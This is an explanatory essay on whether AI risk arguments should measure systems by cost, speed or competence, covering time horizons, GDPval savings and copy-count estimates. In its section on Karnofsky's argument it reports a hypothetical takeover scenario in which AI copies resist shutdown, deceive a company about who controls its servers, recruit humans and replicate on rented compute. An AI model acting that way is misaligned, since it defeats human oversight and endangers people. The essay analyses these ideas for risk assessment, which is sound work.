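# Cost, speed or competence: which measure of AI should arguments about danger use?

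## Three ways to measure what an AI system can do

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on some measure of what AI systems can do. People use at least three: what a system's work costs, how fast it works, and how hard a task it can finish. A system may do easy work cheaply and quickly but be useless at anything difficult. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about how dangerous it is, because they use different measures.

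Suppose a job takes a skilled person five hours at $100 an hour. A hypothetical AI system can attempt the same job for $5, a hundredth of the person's wages, and in six minutes, a fiftieth of the time. The system fails at any job that would take a skilled person more than a day.

The $5 cost will probably make people think first of wages and then of volume. Anyone who could pay for ten people's work, whether they run a call centre or a fraud ring, can now pay for a thousand people's. The six minutes are more of a worry for supervisors. In an eight-hour shift the system does 400 hours of human work, or ten working weeks, and whoever has to check it all can't keep up. The one-day limit sounds more reassuring, because a harmful project that would take a skilled team two years seems out of reach unless someone can split it into day-long pieces. People who care most about that limit mainly want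 to know how quickly it is changing.

### Cost and speed

The $5 is the price of one attempt at a task, whether or not the system succeeds. It pays mainly for inference compute, which is the computing used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

Users pay for failed attempts too. To account for this, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If the invented system succeeds half the time, a correct result takes two attempts on average and costs $10. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite, meaning that the task is infeasible for that system.

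That still leaves out the cost of checking which attempts worked. From here on, cost per success means the full cost of one acceptable result, including failed attempts, checking and repair. Suppose a $100-an-hour employee spends twelve minutes checking each attempt. Checking adds $20, so each attempt costs $25 and each success $50. The cost ratio, meaning the AI cost of completing a task divided by what a person would earn for it, rises from a hundredth to a tenth. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, each success costs $500, as much as paying a person to do the task.

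So it matters a good deal which of these numbers someone is quoting. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that more than 80% of their successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer on $143.61 an hour would have earned for the same task. That figure covers the runs that worked, without the failures or the checking. When the same team asked software maintainers to grade AI solutions by hand, each one took them 3.5 minutes on average, or about $8 at the same hourly rate. (What the newest systems cost per hour is in dispute.)

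The system with the lowest price per attempt can cost more per correct answer. Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and compared the cost of a correct answer when the user can also fall back on a human expert. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost about $0.00005 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and about $0.02 with OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through problems at length. For problems from a hard school mathematics competition, it cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.85 with o1.

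The formula makes the questionable assumption that attempts are independent, so a user who keeps trying will always succeed eventually. The evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), where most of the Kwa team worked, has examined the failures of one 2025 system, a GPT-5 agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So even when the average success rate is one half, there can be many tasks on which a user could keep paying $5 for another attempt and never succeed.

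Speed also has more than one meaning. Working speed is how fast a system thinks and acts compared with a person doing the same work. METR estimates that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. Working speed is only partly a property of the model. It also depends heavily on which company runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent, so METR does not publish exact times.

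The pace of events is how fast the world changes because of AI, compared with how fast people can notice and respond. A system fifty times faster than its users may not change the pace of events if its results wait three weeks for a laboratory test or a signature. Slow systems in large enough numbers might increase it. The AI developer Anthropic has a similar measure in its safety rules. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company set a threshold at the point where overall AI progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause. That threshold compares progress with a past rate and doesn't account for how quickly people could respond.

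### Competence, and how a time horizon is measured

Competence means the hardest tasks a system can do at a stated reliability, regardless of cost or time. Many developers tie their safety commitments to capability thresholds, the levels of competence at which they say stronger safeguards are required. Difficulty has no obvious unit, so Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring it with a time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

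They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). Among the longest was an eight-hour job of making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 sessions adding up to 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts; where the team had no successful attempt to go on, it estimated. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

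p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β.

The curve also shows that real systems' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, unlike those of the invented system, which "fails on everything harder than a day's work". Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which systems succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% length. If it is five times shorter, a system with an eight-hour horizon would manage 80% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the system would also manage 20% of tasks that take a working week. The 20% figure deserves some caution, since the method does not fit the two ends of the curve separately.

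One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time the system can work alone, but the formula doesn't include the system's own working time. The invented system, fifty times faster than a person, would finish an eight-hour task in under ten minutes. A rival that needed a week for the same task would have the same horizon if it succeeded as often and the testers let it run. Spending mostly doesn't affect the horizon either, because the testers try to set the limits high enough that more spending would no longer help much.

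The word "serial" matters in that description. On METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The volume of such work belongs under cost. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

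How long a task takes a person depends on how well they know the project. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real repairs from one of their own code repositories and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the AI systems of the time failed the task in all 30 tries. METR reads its task lengths as the time a competent new hire or freelancer would need if they had never seen the project. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on this reading, the best public models had reached tasks of about a working week by November 2026.

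### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The split between cost, speed and competence resembles an older distinction in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms that a machine surpassing people might take. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to the ways a baker might be better: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

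Speed superintelligence corresponds closely to working speed. Collective superintelligence corresponds more loosely to cost. The price of running one copy determines how many copies anyone can afford, but a million cheap copies amount to a collective superintelligence only if the job splits into parts that can run in parallel and somebody or something coordinates them. The reading-group summary gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet: one person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one.

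Quality corresponds closely to competence, except that it also requires a minimum speed. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind, whereas competence as defined above doesn't depend on speed. A machine that took a century to find a proof no human could find would be highly competent but would not meet Bostrom's description.

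Bostrom also thought that although the three forms differ in what they can do directly, each might eventually be able to do whatever the others can, because it could be used to build them. If so, the choice of measure would matter less in the long run than it seems to, though it could still matter a lot in the meantime.

### What a unit of risk would have to do

The word "danger" covers both economic impact and catastrophe, which should be named separately. Economic impact means ordinary disruption and growth, including changes in wages, jobs and prices, and firms thriving or closing. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or comparable damage. Economic impact adds up over millions of tasks, so a system's usual reliability matters a great deal, and the METR author notes that some tasks are not worth automating below a 98% success rate. A catastrophe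 might need only one project to succeed once. Kwa and colleagues nonetheless used a single milestone for both, forecasting when systems would reach a one-month horizon because such systems might produce large economic value and might also be capable of catastrophic actions.

For either kind of danger, a good measure would have to be available before the harm happens, allow fair comparisons between systems, and rise when the danger rises.

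Prices are available early, since a developer usually publishes them on the day it releases a model. Cost per success is less helpful as a warning, because it is infinite for a task that no system can yet do and may stay infinite until one new model brings it down to $50. Nobody can measure the pace of events until the events begin. Testers can measure a time horizon early and on harmless tasks, but only if they have long enough tasks. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

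Dollars and minutes are easy to compare because doubling them has a clear meaning, but it is not clear what doubling competence would mean. The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* interprets METR as hoping that the time horizon can serve as a sort of "omnibenchmark", a common unit for roughly any model on roughly any task. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for the AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by field, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

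The choice of tasks matters even within software. In a March analysis, METR (2026) judged it a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of statistics. The human timings add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to account for failed human attempts, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The measure is therefore fairly reliable for estimating how fast competence is growing, but not for ranking two rival models 20% apart.

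The hardest requirement for a measure is that it rise as the danger rises, and even a precise measure can fail to do this. Measurement specialists call the issue construct validity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that in AI safety testing, the term concerns the link between the tasks in a test and the real harms they stand in for, which benchmark designers often assume without justifying. A fall in the price of translating menus probably has little to do with catastrophe. A system that can complete longer software tasks may or may not be better at running a laboratory, and one that answers in half the time is more dangerous only where the delay was protecting somebody.

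Instead of using a proxy for danger, one could estimate the expected harm directly by multiplying its probability by its size. This estimate rises with the danger by definition, but it has to be made before the harm occurs. The usual tools for making it come from insurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes them as very useful for risks that translate easily into monetary damage, but warns that they can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

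## The case for cost

People who favor measuring AI by cost argue that a capability changes the world when it becomes cheap enough to use widely. An AI system that did a lawyer's work for $10,000 an hour would attract a lot of press but change the legal profession little. At $10 an hour, the same system could transform the profession without being any more competent.

Some definitions of human-level AI already include cost. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed AI researchers every few years since 2016, ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the definition depends on what the machines cost but not on how many people use them.

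Firms make a similar comparison, because a system that can do a task isn't necessarily worth buying. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs least after allowing for risks such as unreliable work, legal trouble and a damaged reputation. In the simplest version, the cheapest worker gets the whole task, so if a person costs $100, a fall in the AI's cost from $101 to $99 moves all the work from the person to the AI. A gradual fall in cost could therefore produce a sudden change in who does the work. Real firms would probably move less abruptly, since switching costs money, but the model is still a reason to treat a few years of little change in an occupation as weak evidence about the next few.

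### What a finished task costs

When an attempt fails, a firm can usually fall back on a person instead of paying for one attempt after another. Suppose an employee asks an AI system to do a task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The firm pays for the attempt and the check every time, and for the human work only when the attempt fails. If a is the price of the attempt, c the cost of checking, s the success rate and H the cost of having a person do the task, then on average

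cost of a finished task = a + c + (1 − s) × H

Suppose an AI attempt at a task costs $1, checking it costs $20, and a person would charge $100 to do the task. If half the attempts fail and the person does those tasks instead, the average cost of a finished task is $1 + $20 + $50 = $71. The attempt costs 1% as much as the person, but the firm saves only 29%.

Making the attempt even cheaper barely helps. At one cent an attempt, the finished task costs $70.01. Raising the success rate to 90% brings it down to $31, and halving the cost of checking brings it to $61. A free system that never failed would still cost $20 a task for as long as somebody had to check it. (The employee could also ask the system to try again, which would bring the average down to $42 if every new attempt had the same even chance of working, though often it doesn't.)

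The formula also gives a break-even point. Using the AI saves money only if s × H is greater than a + c, which in this example means a success rate above 21%. Below that, the firm would spend less by skipping the AI and paying the person, even if the price per attempt looks low.

Cost, properly counted, therefore already includes a good deal of competence. The cost of a finished task depends on the success rate, which the price per attempt leaves out.

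### GDPval's two sets of numbers

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to real office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and picked 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced in their jobs. Many of the tasks involve spreadsheets, slide decks, design files or video as well as text.

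For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's. The researchers removed the labels, but graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's from its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best system in the test, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

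The team had cost figures only for OpenAI's own models. On average an expert needed 404 minutes for a task, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation, and checking an AI system's version took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the expert, which works out at four and a half minutes and 76 cents an attempt. But its work beat the expert's only 39% of the time. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

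$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

That is a saving of 15%. The table shows the results for all four models. A number below 1 means using the model cost more, or took longer, than having the expert do the task alone.

| Model | Beat the expert | Times cheaper, attempt only | Times cheaper, with checking and repair | Times faster, attempt only | Times faster, with checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
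| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 90 | 1.12 |

The two cost columns show opposite trends. GPT-4o has by far the lowest price, about seven cents an attempt, and is the only model that loses money. GPT-5 costs about eleven times as much per attempt and saves the most. A finished task costs $307 with GPT-5, but less than a dollar of that is for the AI, so making the model free would barely change the total. If a later model at the same price beat the expert 80% of the time, the finished task would cost about $159, less than half what the expert charges. All four models are now old, and success rates on these tasks were rising steadily when the team ran the test.

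The 15% is probably too low in two respects. First, the formula assumes that whenever the AI's work loses, it is worthless and an expert has to start again. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at a sample of GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". A firm that redid only those tasks, at most 18% of the total, would pay about $151 a task and save well over half. Second, the formula includes the cost of checking the AI's work but not the expert's, which most firms would also check.

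Other factors suggest that the $54 saving may be too high. The tasks came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the instructions to less than half their length. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or a little under 2% of all its attempts, as catastrophic. If the person checking missed these mistakes, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the saving. An average loss that large may be unlikely in office work, but $3,000 looks quite low for medicine or law.

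### From one task to the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu has a simple way to get from savings on single tasks to the effect on a whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 5% of GDP and makes them 14% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same things with 0.7% fewer resources. Acemoglu uses inputs close to these and forecasts a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

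With this formula, even a very low price per attempt hardly matters if AI affects few tasks. If AI did that 5% of tasks for free, the gain still could not exceed 5%. GDPval's figures give a larger gain than Acemoglu's, but still a modest one. People in the 44 occupations earn about a tenth of US GDP, so a 15% saving on all their work would come to about 1.5% of GDP. This generously assumes that everything they do resembles a GDPval task.

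The main reply is that Acemoglu counted the wrong savings. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that his paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, especially research and development. Cheaper research produces new methods and products, which can raise productivity again every year, while a cheaper spreadsheet is a one-off saving. The essay suggests that even a mild change, in which more fields use a lot of computing to make discoveries, could double the rate of productivity growth. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, doubling that rate would add about 10% over a decade, fifteen times Acemoglu's figure.

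The research organisation Epoch AI makes a related argument in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. A shortage of workers limits growth, and nobody can double the human population in a year, but chipmakers can double the number of AI chips. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and the economy with it.

Acemoglu's formula seems sound as a measure of the saving from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It would badly underestimate the effect of AI systems that could do research by themselves. How much it underestimates AI's effect therefore depends on what AI systems can do, and we can't infer that from their price.

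### Who can afford an attack

The price per attempt is a much better guide to what a criminal saves than to what a firm saves. The firm in the earlier example paid $1 for an attempt and another $70 for checking and repair. A fraudster who sends people fake invoices doesn't pay for checking or repair, because the victims do the checking and the fraudster can discard any invoice that fools nobody.

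Suppose a tailored approach to a fraud victim takes $100 of a skilled person's time and works once in 200 attempts. Each success then costs $20,000, so a scam that brings in $5,000 a time loses money. If an AI system can write an equally convincing approach for $1, each success costs $200 and the scam is very profitable. The fraudster's costs fall by 99%, whereas the firm saved 29% when an AI attempt was also 100 times cheaper than a person's.

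Lower costs also change who can attempt something. Some attacks are rare partly because they need a lot of skilled labour. The governments and large organisations that could pay for them usually have good reasons not to, and most of the people who might want to carry them out can't afford them. Suppose an attack needs $10 million of skilled work, 50,000 people and organisations can afford it, and one in a million of those who can afford it would go ahead. Most likely nobody does. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000 and 100 million people can now afford it, about a hundred of them would go ahead, even though nobody has become more malicious and the attack is no more sophisticated.

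The argument is strongest for fraud and routine hacking, where a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and they can try thousands of targets. It is weaker for catastrophes. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon can't send out a thousand designs and wait to see which one works. Testing each design takes a laboratory, so checking becomes expensive again, and a failed attempt may injure the attacker or alert the police. Cheap AI labour also doesn't lower the price of materials and equipment. Defenders can use the same cheap labour, although a hospital or bank has to check an AI system's repairs before installing them.

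All of this assumes that the system can do the work. If no AI system can help with the hardest step of an attack, the only people who can carry it out are those who could already do so without AI.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

If AI is cheap, there will also be a lot of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based an argument about catastrophe on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks machines with roughly human abilities would be dangerous if there were a great many of them and they worked together. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had mostly worried about machines far more intelligent than people.

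The essay leaves aside why AI systems might attack people and asks only whether they would win. Its starting point is that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so any company that can train one human-level system already owns enough computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky took figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them for a system built around 2036. Training would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and one copy would need about 10^14 operations a second to run:

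10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to create the first copy could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky imagines each copy with the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

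Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems would find a way to keep running if people tried to switch the computers off. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or take over a company's servers and make it look as if they were still working for the company. Once they were safe from being switched off, they could go on recruiting people, making money and developing weapons.

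Governments might try to prevent this by allowing only a few human-level systems to run. The low cost of a copy matters most here, because anyone who could rent enough computing power could turn one escaped system into thousands. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A high running cost would give some protection, because each extra copy would need a lot of hardware, which somebody might notice.

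### Redoing the estimate

Karnofsky was guessing about 2036, and Epoch AI has since produced estimates from real hardware. It estimated that OpenAI's models were generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 (a token is a word or part of a word). A person thinking at 380 words a minute processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure the output matched that of between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that there were about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, who could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

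The same hardware allows a rough check of Karnofsky's assumptions. It could perform about 10^25 operations a day. If each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, as Karnofsky assumes, that is enough to run about 1.2 million copies around the clock, which would work as many hours as 5 million full-time employees. This is close to Epoch AI's number. Karnofsky's assumption that training takes 10^30 operations was much further from 2025 conditions, since that would have kept the same hardware busy for about 270 years. Karnofsky gets hundreds of millions of copies by imagining far more computers than any company had in 2025.

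But those computers are arriving quickly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that those chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, Li and Bye equate this to the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

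These totals cover the whole world's new AI chips, whereas Karnofsky considered the computers used for one training run. A company that held a tenth of the chips and used them only to run agents could run between 3 million and 17 million on the best models. That is well short of 300 million, but the gap may soon close. If one company's capacity to run agents grew at the rate Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it would go from 1.2 million copies in 2025 to 300 million in 2029.

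Other forecasts have fewer copies working faster. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

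The number of copies also depends heavily on the model. Switching from the best models to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number by more than ten. If human-level work requires a very large model, or one that generates a lot of reasoning for each step, the number of human-level copies could be much smaller than any of these estimates.

### Whether many weak systems add up

Many limited systems together might not be able to do anything that one of them couldn't. For example, a thousand beginners voting on every move would still lose to a chess grandmaster.

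The technologist Ramez Naam makes this objection in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), arguing that running more agents mostly gets a set of problems solved sooner. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew to 124 times its earlier level, while the number of experiments per researcher grew to only 1.6 times. Those figures cover all AI use rather than teams of agents specifically, but they suggest that a lot of extra AI activity can produce little extra research.

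Some evidence supports the other side. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, mentions that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If they are right, using many agents helped solve a problem about as hard as any in mathematics. But those agents were copies of a very capable model, so the result is little evidence of what weak models could do.

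The economist Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) why extra researchers can add so little. Adding an identical car factory doubles the number of cars made, but an identical research team would just write the same paper again. Even when somebody can divide and coordinate the research, some steps have to wait for others. Engineers at a robot factory have to try out one set of improvements before they can design the next, so they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are.

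Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

People who worry about the number of AI systems reply that organisations of ordinary people regularly do what none of their members could do alone. An aircraft company can design and build an airliner, which no single engineer could, even though few of its employees are geniuses. AI systems might also be easier to organise than people. Trammell accepts much of this. New copies can start with everything existing copies know, share code and notes without years of training, and presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Developers might also learn to make the copies differ more in how they think than people do. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large jump in the number of researchers who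 can usefully work together, though there would still be a limit at any given time.

The reply is convincing if each copy is about as capable as a human employee, as Karnofsky assumes, but much less so for weaker systems. An aircraft company depends on people who can look after one part of a design for months and notice when it no longer fits someone else's part. Hiring more people who can't do that would mostly create more work for those who can. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

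Once the copies reach that standard, their exact number may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a commentary on Karnofsky's essay, finds the essay's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on hundreds of millions of copies. If a few million would be enough, then by the 2025 estimates OpenAI already had roughly the hardware to run them, and mainly lacked a model good enough to copy.

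## The case for speed

People who worry mainly about speed worry that a mistake or an attack could do its damage before anyone notices it and works out how to respond. They don't have to assume that AI systems will be numerous or brilliant.

Suppose an employee misunderstands an instruction at nine in the morning and a supervisor spots the mistake at five. The firm loses a day's work. If an AI system that works fifty times faster than a person makes the same mistake, the supervisor finds 400 hours of wrong work, and other people may already have relied on some of it. The system's mistake is no cleverer than the employee's, and the supervisor catches it just as quickly. The loss is fifty times larger because

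damage before correction = damage per hour × hours taken to notice, decide and act

and the damage per hour has gone up while the supervisor's reaction time has stayed the same. To keep the loss to one day's work, the supervisor would have to catch the mistake in under ten minutes.

### AI Impacts' four steps

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) applies this reasoning to the whole world. AI Impacts is the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument has four steps:

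1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change gives them less control.
3. Events may eventually move so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres every second. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake, and so will hit an obstacle 40 metres away however good the brakes are.

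The claim that people need time is hard to dispute. Societies stay safe mostly by noticing problems while they are small, preparing for those they can foresee, and understanding a situation before acting on it. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987. Thirteen years was quick enough because the damage built up slowly, but if the damage had taken only two years, they would have acted too late.

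The last step is more doubtful. AI systems that reliably wanted what people want might run things very fast and well, so the argument needs a further reason to expect a bad outcome. AI Impacts also lists the objection that deliberate steering may have contributed little to civilisation's survival so far. The ozone agreement is some evidence against this objection, but it is only one success.

The argument works with several kinds of speed. In one version, AI systems work much faster than the people they replace. The other three concern the pace of events: new AI systems might arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did, AI might produce other technologies (such as weapons) much faster, or new technology might change society much faster.

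These versions need different evidence. Timing a system on a set of tasks measures its working speed, but not how quickly society is changing. Events could also speed up without any one system working faster, if new models kept arriving every few months. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, is concerned about how quickly new AI arrives. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning signs, researchers and governments have less time to act on the warnings. Faster AI research would shorten that time even if the finished systems worked no faster than people.

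AI Impacts also mentions the objection that the argument would apply to many technologies, so it may be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. The telegraph, for example, cut the time a message took to cross the Atlantic from many days to minutes, and people stayed in control. But AI systems can speed up decisions as well as messages, whereas people using the telegraph still took as long as they liked to decide what to do.

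### Ten bits per second

How fast can a person decide things? Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people get through about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for instance, manages 120 words a minute:

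2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The figure of one bit per character is low because English is predictable, and a reader can often guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for very different activities. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second. People's senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second, almost none of which affects what they do.

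The exact number is disputed. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which describes the 10-bit figure as contested, gives about 39 for speech. The number also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as which key someone presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

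For someone supervising an AI system, though, the conscious tasks are the ones that matter. On Zheng and Meister's figures, a fast typist writes at 10 bits per second and a person reads at 28 to 45, so one reader could just keep up with three or four fast typists without stopping to think. If an AI system wrote as fast as fifty typists, reading its output would take 11 to 18 people.

The figure doesn't measure how good a decision is. A judge who thinks for a week and then says "guilty" has produced at most one bit, and a quicker judge might have reached the wrong verdict.

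Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as support for worrying about AI. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 384*, he wrote that the best argument for AI risk is about how fast people think compared with machines. He quoted a passage in which Zheng and Meister describe a snail crossing a highway. The snail copes well with slow threats, but a car is far too fast for it, even if the driver is neither clever nor hostile.

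### Critch's slow-motion video

Clark also recommends an argument by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Over about twelve years of explaining AI risk, Critch noticed that people often ask for one story of how AI could go wrong. When they hear one, they think of a way to prevent it, then stop worrying. So he began instead with a video shot from a train pulling into a station, slowed down until the people on the platform hardly seem to move.

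Critch then compares a transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, with a neuron. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second and a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the transistor is about ten million times faster. Critch asks readers to imagine advanced AI all over the world deciding and acting faster than humans by the same factor. In one calendar year the systems would have ten million years of experience, and if a person hesitated for a second, the systems would have the equivalent of nearly four months to act. People would look to them much as plants or rocks look to us. The systems might take people apart for materials, with about as much regard as human civilisation has shown for plants and insects.

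He had tried this on around thirty people, about half of whom saw the video. He thought those who saw it spent much longer coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong. That is evidence that the video is persuasive, but not that the argument is correct. Critch concedes that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to be dangerous, though he thinks it matters a great deal in many scenarios.

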